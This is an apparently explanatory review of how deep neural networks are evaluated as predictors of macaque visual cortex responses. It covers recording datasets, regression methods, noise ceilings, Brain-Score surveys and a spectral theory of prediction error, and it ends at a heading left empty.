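# How well deep networks predict macaque visual cortex, and what similar scores can hide

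## How a network's features are compared with recordings from visual cortex

Deep neural networks trained to recognize objects in photographs are also useful models of the brain. A deep network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, with weights set by training, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero. Earlier models of visual neurons used hand-designed filters, which worked reasonably well for the first cortical areas but were hard to extend to later ones. Deep networks now give the best available predictions of neural responses in those later areas, according to *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli, 2026).

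In the standard test, researchers show images to a macaque monkey while electrodes record from its visual cortex. They run the same images through a network and fit a linear regression that predicts the recorded responses from the network's internal activity. They then test the regression on images that were not used to fit it. The accuracy of these predictions, usually a correlation adjusted for noise in the recordings, is the network's predictivity score. The network's features and the fitted regression together form an encoding model of the cortical area.

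Canatar, Feather and colleagues noted in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) that networks with different architectures and training often reach similar scores. This happens even when other comparisons show clear differences between the networks. Whether similar scores imply similar representations depends on which differences the regression can detect, which in turn depends on the recordings and how the regression is fitted.

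### The ventral stream and its recordings

The recordings come from the ventral stream, the chain of cortical areas that supports object recognition in primates. It runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to simple features, such as edges of a certain orientation, in a small part of the visual field. Neurons in later areas respond to more complex patterns over larger regions. IT responses distinguish objects despite changes in position, size, pose and background, and a linear classifier can often identify an object's category from them, as Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) explain in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*.

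An electrode in the cortex picks up brief voltage pulses, or spikes, from the neurons around its tip. If one neuron's spikes stand out, researchers can isolate that neuron as a "single unit". Otherwise they keep the pooled activity of several neighbours, a "multi-unit" response. Either way, each recording site usually contributes one number per image, the firing rate in a short window after the image appears. Cadieu and colleagues used the window from 70 to 170 milliseconds, which allows for the time the signal takes to reach IT.

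Isolated neurons are the gold standard, but they take a lot of recording time. Cadieu and colleagues obtained 168 multi-unit sites in IT from two monkeys, with 47 repetitions of each image, but only 40 isolated neurons, with 6 repetitions. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* points out that multi-unit arrays tend to sit in central and posterior IT, where they are easier to place, so anterior IT, at the far end of the stream, gets less coverage.

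Much of the work on V1 and V2 relies on recordings by Freeman, Ziemba and colleagues from 102 isolated neurons in V1 and 103 in V2. The images shown during the recordings contain no objects. According to Yerxa and colleagues, the experimenters started with 15 photographs of textures such as tree bark and used an algorithm to adjust white noise until its statistics matched those of a photograph. They made a second set of images by scrambling the phases of these synthetic textures, which preserves the energy at each spatial frequency but destroys the higher-order structure. The full set has 450 images, and the public version that Canatar and colleagues analysed has 135.

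The usual source of V4 and IT recordings is a dataset by Majaj, Hong and colleagues, with 88 multi-unit sites in V4, 168 in IT, and 3,200 images. Elmoznino and Bonner (*High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*) describe the images as gray-scale composites made by pasting 64 cropped objects from 8 categories onto natural scenes at various positions, orientations and sizes. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a 100-millisecond gap. Analysts average the firing rates over repetitions and pool the sites from the two monkeys, as in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*.

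In 2025, Papale, Wang and colleagues published a much larger dataset in *An extensive dataset of spiking activity*. It contains recordings from V1, V4 and IT (but not V2) in two monkeys, who viewed images from THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. The monkeys saw 12 photographs of each kind once, for a total of 22,248 training images, and another 100 test images 30 times each. The dataset therefore has 22,348 different images. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) gives a total of 25,248 images, which matches the number of training images plus the 3,000 test presentations.

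These sites are multi-unit and vary widely in quality, so every study has to decide which ones to keep. Papale and colleagues supply a reliability value for each electrode. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) keeps electrodes whose responses to the test images have an average correlation above 0.3 between repetitions, which leaves 117 IT sites in one monkey and 141 in the other. *Multimodal Scaling Laws* uses a threshold of 10%. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) uses only the 50 most reliable channels in V1 and in V4, with mean reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.90 respectively. An average score over 50 selected channels describes a different population from an average over several hundred ordinary ones, even when both come from the same dataset.

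### From images to predictions

The first step is to feed the network the images that the monkeys saw, which requires an assumption about scale because the network's input is measured in pixels and the monkey's view in degrees. Yerxa and colleagues follow the convention that an input 224 pixels wide covers 8 degrees of the visual field, so textures that spanned 4 degrees for the monkey fill a central disc 112 pixels across.

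The next step is to choose a model stage, meaning one layer or block of the network. The features are that stage's activations, flattened into one long list of numbers per image. Canatar and colleagues treated each of 516 stages from 32 networks as a separate encoding model. Yerxa and colleagues tried all layers of a network and reported the best one for each area. Choosing the best layer on the same images used to compute the score favours networks with many layers, though probably not by much when neighbouring layers have similar scores. Using a separate set of images to choose the layer avoids this problem.

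Write X for the table of features, with one row per training image and one column per feature, and Y for the table of neural responses, with one row per image and one column per recording site. The regression looks for a table of weights β that makes Xβ close to Y. Ridge regression chooses the β that minimizes

‖Xβ − Y‖² + α‖β‖²

where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the error on the training images. The second is a penalty on large weights, and the number α sets its strength. Studies differ widely here. Canatar and colleagues fixed α at 10⁻¹⁴, which is almost no penalty. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) tries 21 strengths and selects one for each recording site, so that noisy sites can have a stronger penalty than clean ones.

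Partial least squares (PLS) is an alternative to ridge regression. It finds the weighted combination of features whose values across the training images covary most strongly with the neural responses, uses that combination as a predictor, removes what the predictor accounts for, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, often 25. Limiting the number of combinations reduces overfitting, as the penalty does in ridge regression.

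After fitting the weights β, researchers multiply the features of the held-out images by them to predict each site's response to each image. For each site, they correlate the predicted and recorded responses across images. They then take the median over sites so that a few very good or very bad sites do not dominate the score. In cross-validation, they repeat the whole process with a different portion of the images held out each time and average the results.

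### Why a linear map, and why so many features

The regression is needed because no unit in a network corresponds to any particular neuron. Electrodes sample a few hundred sites from a vast population, and the sample differs between monkeys. The regression therefore tests whether the neural responses can be reproduced by reweighting the network's features. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) state the underlying assumption that the reproducible part of every subject's responses lies in a common space spanned by the model's features, and that subjects differ only in how their recordings mix those features.

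A linear map can add, subtract and rescale a network's features but cannot build new nonlinear ones, so the network itself must do any nonlinear computation needed to predict the responses. A powerful nonlinear regression could in principle compute IT-like responses from raw pixels, and a good score would then reflect the regression more than the network.

This argument is weaker than it looks because there are so many features. For a standard input, the first convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used network, produces 64 maps of 112 by 112 values, or 802,816 features. Canatar and colleagues trained on 60% of the images, which came to 1,920 for V4 and IT and only 81 for V1 and V2. With so many more features than images, infinitely many sets of weights will typically reproduce the training responses exactly, including their noise. A perfect fit to the training images is therefore uninformative,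 and all the evidence comes from the held-out images.

Yerxa and colleagues object that regressing thousands of model units onto each neuron risks overfitting and permits a generic approximation that offers little insight into biology. They also describe an extreme case in which one network might carry everything needed to predict a neuron in a single unit, while another spreads the same information over all its units. The two encoding models could still make identical predictions for every image.

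Held-out prediction can nevertheless succeed, because the penalty selects one solution among the many: the one with the smallest weights. Some algebra shows what this solution depends on. For a new image with features x, the ridge prediction is

x Xᵀ (XXᵀ + αI)⁻¹ Y

where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. The features enter this formula only through x Xᵀ and XXᵀ, which contain inner products between images: multiply two images' features pairwise and add up the products. However many features there are, the fit has no more freedom per site than there are training images. Two networks with the same inner products between all images make the same predictions and get the same score, whatever their individual units do.

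### Representational geometry

The table of inner products between a network's responses to every pair of images is its Gram matrix. It records the network's representational geometry, that is, how the responses to a set of images lie relative to one another. Take a toy network with two units and three images. The first photograph of a dog produces the activations (3, 1), a second one (3, 0), and a truck (0, 2). The Gram matrix is

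| | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Dog 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Truck | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The distance between any two images can be calculated from the table. The squared distance is the sum of their diagonal entries minus twice the entry they share. The dogs are therefore at a squared distance of 10 + 9 − 18 = 1, and the first dog and the truck are at 10 + 4 − 4 = 10. Swapping the two units or rotating the axes leaves the table unchanged.

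Tripling the second unit's activations increases the squared distance between the dogs from 1 to 9, and the squared distance from the first dog to the truck from 10 to 18. The second distance is now only twice the first, instead of ten times. An unpenalized regression from these two units still makes the same predictions, because it can cut the second unit's weight to a third. But scaling a unit can change the predictions if the regression penalizes large weights or has more features than images, because it then favors units with larger activations, which need smaller weights. The score therefore depends on both the directions in which a network's responses vary and how much they vary in each.

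Other methods compare geometries directly, with no fitted map. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes a dissimilarity for every pair of images, once from the network's features and once from the neural responses, and correlates the two lists. The dissimilarity is often one minus the correlation between the response patterns to the two images, as in *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026). Centered kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts each feature's mean over the images, then multiplies the two Gram matrices entry by entry, sums the products, and divides by the product of the matrices' Frobenius norms. The result is 1 when the geometries agree up to an overall scale. CKA between the toy network and its stretched version is 0.93.

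RSA and CKA don't reweight a network's features, so each feature counts at the strength it has in the network. This makes them stricter tests of geometry than regression, but their scores also depend more on which neurons the electrodes happened to sample. They also differ from regression in the data they need. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) uses only the THINGS images that the monkeys saw once, on the theoretical ground that trial-to-trial variability has little effect on its similarity estimates.

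### The noise ceiling

A neuron does not respond identically each time the same image appears. Even a perfect model of the image-driven response would miss this variation, so the highest achievable correlation is below 1. For responses averaged over n presentations, Maier and colleagues give this noise ceiling as

√( S / (S + N/n) )

where S is the variance of the image-driven response across images and N the variance of the noise in a single presentation. If S and N are equal, the ceiling is 0.71 for one presentation and 0.98 for thirty. This explains the design of the THINGS recordings, in which many images seen once serve to fit the weights and a few images seen often serve to test them.

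Researchers can't observe the noise-free response, so they have to estimate the ceiling. A common procedure splits the repetitions at random into two halves, averages each half, and computes the correlation r between the two averages. Each half's average is noisier than the average of all repetitions, and the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), corrects for that. The square root of the result is the ceiling. If r is 0.60, the formula gives 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.87.

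The value before taking the square root bounds the share of variance that a model can explain, and the value after it bounds the correlation. Maier and colleagues cite work by van Bree and colleagues showing that researchers often confuse the two. In the example, a model with a raw correlation of 0.60 has a corrected score of 0.69, but mistakenly dividing by the value before the root gives 0.80.

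Ceiling estimates can be wrong even when the formulas are used correctly. Maier and colleagues found that existing estimators give values that are too low in various settings, and dividing a score by a ceiling that is too low inflates it. One cause is that the subject's internal state changes from trial to trial, which seems a realistic worry for recordings made over several days. Their tests used existing datasets of brain scans and scalp recordings, though, so the size of the error for the macaque data is unknown. Rankings are safer than absolute values, because dividing all networks' scores by the same ceiling cannot change their order.

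### Brain-Score and the problem of comparing numbers

Brain-Score is a public platform that scores networks on many such datasets, with no single metric for all of them. According to its *Source code for brainscore_vision*, each benchmark combines an experimental paradigm, a set of primate measurements, a comparison metric and a ceiling. For the IT recordings of Majaj, Hong and colleagues, the metric is still PLS. *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, by Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), describes the official procedure as fitting PLS with 25 components, taking the median correlation over the 168 sites, averaging over the cross-validation folds, and dividing by a ceiling of 0.82. BERG's *brainscore vision* lists the public benchmarks for V1, V2 and V4 as PLS benchmarks too.

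Methods vary more outside Brain-Score. Stanford's *lecture BBScore* presents a toolkit that offers 21 metrics, including ridge regression, PLS and RSA, and reports results as a correlation or as R², the share of variance explained. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) fits ridge regression to the THINGS recordings from IT with five-fold cross-validation and reports a mean correlation, with noise ceilings of 0.71 and 0.83. *Zero-shot World Models* uses the same recordings with ten-fold cross-validation and a noise-corrected correlation. Canatar and colleagues report a prediction error, the squared error divided by the total squared response. This measure pools all sites, so strongly responding sites count for more, and it is not corrected for noise.

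If a network's predictions correlate with the responses at 0.60, the squared correlation is 0.36. Dividing the correlation by a ceiling of 0.82 gives 0.73, and squaring that result gives 0.54. For responses with a mean of zero, the prediction error is 0.64 at best. It can be much worse because, unlike the correlation, it depends on the scale of the predictions. Doubling all the predictions leaves the correlation at 0.60 but raises the error from 0.64 to 1.00.

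How the images are split into training and test sets matters as much as the formula. More training images usually improve the predictions, and the score also depends on how much the test images differ from the training images. The 3,200 object images show only 64 objects, about 50 times each, so a random split puts practically every object in both sets, and the regression almost never has to predict the response to an unfamiliar object.

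Scores of 0.5 in one study and 0.6 in another therefore can't be used to decide which network is the better model. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, and rankings across methods are too, to some extent. Canatar and colleagues found that ranking networks by ridge prediction error gives nearly the same order as ranking them with Brain-Score's PLS method.

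## Surveys of many networks: how high the scores are and how close together

Scores from different studies are hard to compare, so the best evidence on how much networks differ comes from surveys that score many of them in the same way. For an early survey, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, 2014) generated thousands of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The networks had one to three layers and random filter weights, and they differed in 57 parameters, such as the number of layers and filter size. The team measured how well a linear classifier could use each network's output to sort 5,760 object images into eight categories, and how well a regression from the same output predicted responses at 168 IT sites.

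Networks that were better at categorization also tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 across 2,016 networks with randomly drawn parameters, and 0.78 across 2,043 networks from a search for better categorization that used no neural data. The best of these networks predicted IT as well as networks selected for predicting IT.

Yamins and colleagues then built a larger, four-layer network. It explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model and equivalent to a noise-corrected correlation of about 0.70. Category information alone could not account for this, since a hypothetical observer who knew every image's category label predicted IT better than chance but much worse than the network did. Cadieu and colleagues found the same relation between recognition and prediction in a smaller comparison of three deep networks with three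 older models.

If the relation held, engineers would produce better models of IT simply by improving object recognition. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues checked this on dozens of newer networks in *Brain-Score*, the 2018 preprint that introduced the platform. They averaged each network's V4 score, its IT score and a measure of how well its pattern of errors matches that of humans, then compared this average with the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The correlation was 0.92 over the full range of networks, which included some small, randomly assembled ones.

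Among networks that were at least 70% accurate, however, the correlation was no longer significant, and the combined scores were roughly between 0.52 and 0.56. The top three were DenseNet-169, ResNet-101 and CORnet-S, a shallow network with recurrent connections. PNASNet, the most accurate network in the survey at 82.9%, was not among them. Correlations usually shrink when the range of accuracies narrows, so this result did not yet show that neural prediction had stopped improving with recognition accuracy.

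### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best networks explain about half of the neural variance on Brain-Score's main IT benchmark, according to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025). The benchmark uses the same recordings as Yamins and colleagues, whose network explained 48.5% in 2014. The procedures differ somewhat, so a gap of a few points would mean little. Still, a decade of rapid progress in machine vision seems to have done little to improve predictions of these recordings.

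*Multimodal Scaling Laws* reports newer scores for over 600 networks on eight datasets, three of them from macaques. One of the networks is a small vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to combine. After further training on neural data, it scores 0.72 on the V4 and IT recordings of Majaj, Hong and colleagues. On the THINGS recordings, linear regression gives an average score of 0.80 across V1, V4 and IT. Both scores are noise-corrected correlations, equivalent to about 52% and 64% of the explainable variance.

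The remaining distance to the noise ceiling is therefore large, but not all of it is due to the networks. The score on the THINGS recordings keeps rising as more images are used to fit the regression, and the fitted trend levels off only above 0.9. The score also depends on the form of the mapping. When Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf replaced the linear regression with a small attention module, shared by both monkeys, that learns how to combine features from different parts of the image, the score rose from 0.80 to 0.85 with no change to the network.

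Differences between networks can be much smaller than that. Averaged over all eight datasets, five of them from humans, the small vision transformer scores 0.529 and a far larger version scores 0.539. DINOv2, trained on unlabelled images, and CLIP, trained on images with captions, also score similarly despite large differences in size and training data.

These averages hide some variation between datasets. The paper also compares a ResNet-152 trained to resist adversarial images (images with tiny changes designed to fool a network), a video network called V-JEPA 2, and Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text. Their overall scores are close, but the ResNet does best on the macaque recordings, while Qwen3-VL does best on two kinds of human data, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and magnetoencephalography.

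### Changing one factor at a time

Public networks usually differ in architecture, training images and training method all at once, which makes it hard to attribute a difference in score, or the lack of one, to any of these. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, dealt with this by training more than 600 networks themselves. They varied the architecture, the size of the network and the number of training images, and scored the results on Brain-Score's benchmarks for V1, V2, V4 and IT. Their fitted curve for the neural score is

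S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

where C is the training compute in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations. The curve never rises above 0.48, about half of the noise ceiling. It gives 0.35 for 10¹⁷ operations, 0.42 for 10¹⁹ and 0.45 for 10²¹, so each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the remaining distance to 0.48. The corresponding curve for behaviour, meaning how well a network reproduces the errors that primates make in recognizing objects, has no such limit and approaches 1.

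Architecture mattered most when training data were scarce. ResNets and EfficientNets, two families of convolutional networks, had fairly high scores before any training. Vision transformers and the more recent ConvNeXt networks started lower and needed more images, but with enough training all the families reached similar scores.

The training objective had a similar effect. Gokce and Schrimpf compared supervised training, which uses category labels, with SimCLR and DINO, two self-supervised methods that need no labels. A vision transformer took many more steps to reach a given score under supervised training than under self-supervision, but the choice made little difference for ResNet50. All the combinations of network and training method approached the same plateau.

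The choice of training images had a more lasting effect. The main experiments used ImageNet and EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs that reflects the objects people encounter in daily life. Networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored about as well as the curves for these two sets predicted. But training on Places365, which has 1.8 million photographs of scenes, gave lower scores, and training on handwritten digits hardly helped. The near-ties therefore hold among networks trained on large, varied collections of object photographs, not among trained networks in general.

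Adding data helped more than enlarging the networks. For a given amount of compute C, the best allocation increases the number of images seen roughly as C^0.7 and the number of parameters as C^0.3. The benefit of scale also grew along the ventral stream, from V1 through V2 and V4 to IT.

### Do the most accurate networks predict IT worse?

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) argued in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that networks' predictions of IT have become worse, rather than just levelling off, as the networks have become more accurate on ImageNet. They first saw this pattern in Brain-Score's published results for three IT datasets and then looked for it in a different kind of recording.

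In these recordings, two monkeys each viewed 14 natural photographs many times, each time with the photograph in a different position relative to the point of fixation. This produced a map for each site showing how strongly it responded to each part of the photograph. The 95 sites were in regions of IT that respond strongly to faces, though they also responded to other objects. Linsley and colleagues fitted 135 networks to the recordings with PLS, predicted the maps for held-out photographs, and reported the score from each network's best stage. A ConvNeXt with an ImageNet accuracy of 74.3% predicted the responses as well as a ResNet with 84.9%. Self-supervised training and training against adversarial images did not change the overall pattern.

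Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks and put the turning point on Brain-Score's IT benchmark at an ImageNet accuracy of about 70%. In their own survey, EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

Comparisons like these are good evidence that higher accuracy no longer brings better prediction, but weaker evidence that prediction actually declines. Both papers describe the decline partly in terms of a Pareto frontier, the set of networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and prediction. Such a frontier slopes downward by definition, because a network that was both more accurate and better at prediction than another would exclude the other from the frontier. The 2025 paper also reports that the correlation between accuracy and prediction turns negative beyond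 the turning point. This is better evidence, although a reversal is easier to find when the same data determine where the turning point lies. The face-region recordings cover only 14 images per monkey.

Gokce and Schrimpf's results fit a plateau better than a decline. They scored 94 public networks as well as their own, and neural scores levelled off in the same way, although some of the public networks had very large training sets. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws*, accuracy still correlates with the average score at 0.67 among 142 ImageNet-trained networks with at least 40% accuracy. This does not rule out a decline in IT scores among the most accurate networks, because the range starts far below the supposed turning point and the average includes human data. The plateau is well supported across studies. The decline may be real for particular IT recordings, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

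Linsley and colleagues also trained six networks to recognize objects while relying on the parts of each image that people had marked as important. In both monkeys, these "harmonized" networks predicted IT significantly better than the best of the other networks in their survey.

### Untrained networks and models trained on neural data

A network with random weights provides a baseline for the contribution of architecture alone. Gokce and Schrimpf found that some untrained networks have neural scores clearly above zero, although their match to primate behaviour is close to zero. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* breaks the comparison down by area for a small network with three convolutional layers. It uses RSA, so the values are not predictivity scores. The corrected values from August 2026, for a single random initialization,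 are:

| | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Trained on object categories | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Training improved the match only in V2. This reflects the small network and its training set of tiny images more than training in general, since a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet reached about 0.25 in IT on the same measure. In V1 and V2, though, the ResNet50 did not stand out, with values between 0.14 and 0.21. Much of the match in early areas may come from local filtering followed by a simple nonlinearity, which nearly all of these networks share before training.

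Training affects which stage predicts which area. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* found that most networks predicted V4 best from a later stage than the one that best predicted V1, matching the areas' order in the brain. An untrained network of the same architecture predicted both areas best from the same stage, as did networks trained on some simple tasks, such as finding edges or vanishing points.

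*Multimodal Scaling Laws* reports only modest gains from training networks on neural data as well as images. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf continued training already trained networks on a mixture of object recognition and neural prediction. The small vision transformer's average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Two convolutional networks gained little or nothing. Shuffling the pairing of images and responses lowered the score instead, so the improvement depended on real neural signals.

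Cowley and colleagues trained models directly on V4 responses, then compressed them into models with comparable accuracy and about 5,000 times fewer parameters. Predicting a V4 neuron therefore requires only a tiny fraction of the parameters in a large network, and two similarly accurate models can differ greatly in size and internal organization.

### Similar networks or a weak test?

Surveys of human vision, which use fMRI to measure changes in blood oxygen instead of spikes, have also found near-ties, but researchers interpret them differently. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, Storrs and colleagues found that all the architectures they tested predicted human visual cortex equally well after training and fitting. They concluded that the networks' shared structure, a deep hierarchy of local nonlinear filters, seems to matter more than their differences. Gokce and Schrimpf cite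 another human survey, by Conwell and colleagues (2024), as showing a similar plateau. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), which uses human responses to videos, also reports comparable scores for diverse models but attributes them to the benchmarks' lack of power to distinguish models. Many distinct models count as equivalent under its criterion, which is based on the distribution of scores across participants.

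The small number of test images limits how precisely the macaque recordings can distinguish networks. *Multimodal Scaling Laws* tests on 14 textures for V1 and V2, 100 photographs for the THINGS recordings, and 320 object images for the recordings by Majaj, Hong and colleagues. The standard error of a correlation r over n images is roughly (1 − r²)/√(n − 1). For a site with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.21 with 14 images, 0.08 with 100 and 0.04 with 320. Averaging over sites removes only some of this error, because all the sites respond to the same images. Comparing two networks on the same images also cancels some of it, but a difference of 0.01, like that between the small and large vision transformers, would still be hard to establish on any one of these datasets.

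Noise in the responses is probably a smaller problem in macaques than in humans. The average noise ceilings in the same paper are 0.87 to 0.98 for the three macaque datasets and 0.51 and 0.55 for the two human fMRI datasets.

Choosing the best stage could also bring scores closer together, since a network needs only one stage that fits. The resulting score does not reflect whether the areas are in order, so the untrained network that predicted V1 and V4 from the same stage was not penalized for it. Gokce and Schrimpf chose stages with the same public data that they used for scoring, so they checked their results against Brain-Score's private data. Public and private scores agreed closely, with R² above 0.95 on every benchmark. But that check covered a diverse set of networks, and when scores range widely, R² can be high even if the top networks change order.

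Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that ImageNet accuracy and the size of the training set helped to explain differences in IT prediction among the less accurate networks. Among the more accurate ones, no design choice did, whether architecture, depth, number of parameters or training data. They conclude that the strategies behind the networks' high accuracy are unrelated to those of primate vision. But the same result would appear if the remaining differences in score were mostly measurement error, which no property of the networks would explain.

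The IT benchmarks clearly separate poor networks from good ones. Over the full range of ImageNet-trained networks in *Multimodal Scaling Laws*, accuracy correlates with the IT score at 0.83 for the object images and 0.82 for the THINGS recordings. For V1, the correlation is only 0.38 with the small set of textures but 0.62 with the THINGS recordings, which suggests that a larger and more varied set of images makes the V1 test more sensitive. The harmonized networks also show that scores on an IT test can rise above the usual plateau.

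The near-ties probably have two causes. Large networks trained on similar photographs seem to converge, and existing datasets are too small to rank the top-scoring networks with confidence. Larger datasets would help rank them, but even a precise tie would not show how similar two networks are.

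## Theory: why different geometries can give the same prediction error

Even if recordings were good enough to show that two networks predict a cortical area equally well, the networks' representations could still differ. How much they could differ depends on which changes to a network's features leave the regression's predictions unchanged, and this varies with whether the regression is fit to many images or few.

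### Changes to the features that do not change the predictions

Multiplying a feature table X by an invertible matrix A can rotate, stretch or skew the features, but it loses no information. In an unpenalized regression with more training images than features, if the weights β fit the old features best, the weights A⁻¹β fit the new ones best, because XA·A⁻¹β = Xβ. The predictions for new images also stay the same, so the score does not determine the geometry. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) includes this invariance in its comparison of ways to measure similarity.

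Some researchers see this invariance as an advantage. Their main argument, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), is that the network's next linear layer could undo the change, so the network's overall behaviour need not differ. Kornblith and colleagues disagree because the relative amounts of variation along different directions carry information. Networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components, and gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most.

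They also proved that a measure with this invariance cannot distinguish between networks that have at least as many features as there are images. It gives the same value for all such networks whose responses to the images are linearly independent. The fit to the training images has the same defect.

Predictions for held-out images avoid the problem because, when the regression uses the smallest weights that fit, they depend on the scale of each unit's activations. Suppose a network has two units and the regression has a single training image, which activates both units at 1 and evokes a neural response of 1. The smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5, so the predicted response to a new image that activates only the first unit at 1 is 0.5. Tripling the second unit's activations changes the smallest weights to 0.1 and 0.3, and the prediction for the new image drops to 0.1. With a second,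 linearly independent training image, only one set of weights would fit, and the tripling would not change the prediction.

With few images or a penalty, the geometry determines the score, as the ridge formula showed. But many geometries must share each score, because the Gram matrix for the 3,200 object images has more than five million distinct entries and the score is one number. Finding out how much geometries with the same score can differ requires a formula for the error.

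### Splitting neural responses along a network's eigenvectors

Canatar and colleagues took their formula from research on kernel regression, which is ridge regression written in terms of inner products. It starts by splitting the Gram matrix into eigenvectors. Each eigenvector v_i assigns one number to every image, so it describes a pattern of responses across the image set. Its eigenvalue measures how strongly the network's features vary in that pattern. The toy network with two dogs and a truck has these eigenvectors:

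| Eigenvalue | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.7 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 4.3 | 0.16 | −0.31 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −0.33 |

The pattern with the largest eigenvalue is roughly "dog", and the next is roughly "truck". The last has an eigenvalue of zero, so no weighting of the two units can produce it.

The neural responses also form patterns across the images, and the alignment coefficients measure how much of them lies along each eigenvector:

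W_i = ‖Yᵀv_i‖² / ‖Y‖²

These shares add up to 1, and they are shares of the variance if the responses have a mean of zero. A neuron that responds equally to both dogs and not at all to the truck has 99% of its response along the "dog" pattern. Another neuron's response might rise for the first dog, fall by the same amount for the second and stay at baseline for the truck. In that case, 89% of the response lies along the pattern with eigenvalue zero, and this network cannot predict that part.

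The alignment coefficients depend on the network's eigenvectors but not on its eigenvalues, so two networks can have the same eigenspectrum and different alignment, or the reverse.

### The formula for the prediction error

Let p be the number of training images, α the ridge penalty, and λ_i the eigenvalue of the Gram matrix divided by the total number of images. The expected prediction error is

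E_g(p) = Σ W_i E_i(p), with E_i(p) = κ² / ((1 − γ)(pλ_i + κ)²)

where two further equations determine κ and γ:

κ = α + κ Σ λ_i / (pλ_i + κ)

γ = Σ pλ_i² / (pλ_i + κ)²

All sums run over the eigenvectors. The equation for κ has κ on both sides, so it usually needs a numerical solution. Without training images, every E_i and the total error equal 1. As p grows, E_i shows how much of the error in direction i remains.

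Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived this by calculating how the average error changes with one more training image. The exact change involves the average of a ratio of two random quantities, which they approximated by averaging the numerator and the denominator separately. They then treated p as continuous, which gave a differential equation they could solve. They got the same result with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, extended the result to noisy responses and to responses that the features cannot fully express.

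A shorter derivation by Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, makes the terms easier to interpret. Averaged over possible training sets, the regression recovers a fraction

L_i = pλ_i / (pλ_i + κ)

of the response component along direction i. They call this fraction the direction's learnability. With no penalty, and at least p directions to learn, the learnabilities add up to exactly p. This is because the regression can only fit a p-dimensional part of the response when it has p images. The condition ΣL_i = p is the equation for κ with α set to zero, and a penalty lowers the total below p.

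The part that the regression misses on average contributes W_i(1 − L_i)² to the error. The fitted weights also vary from one training set to another, because the regression attributes some of the variance it has not learned to the wrong directions. This adds L_i²E_g/p in each direction, or γE_g in total, so

E_g = Σ W_i(1 − L_i)² + γE_g

Solving for E_g gives the sum divided by 1 − γ. Substituting κ/(pλ_i + κ) for 1 − L_i then gives the formula above.

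κ acts as a threshold. If pλ_i is nine times κ, the regression recovers 90% of the component on average. If they are equal, it recovers half, and if pλ_i is a ninth of κ, only 10%. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) derives κ as a version of the ridge penalty that has been rescaled to account for the randomness of a finite sample. Even with α at zero, κ stays positive as long as the network has more directions than there are training images. The many directions with small eigenvalues then work like a built-in penalty, which is why regressions with far more features than images can still predict well.

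The factor 1/(1 − γ) measures overfitting. At γ = 0.5, it doubles the error. According to Simon and colleagues, it becomes very large when the top p directions take up all the learnability.

### Why directions with large eigenvalues come first

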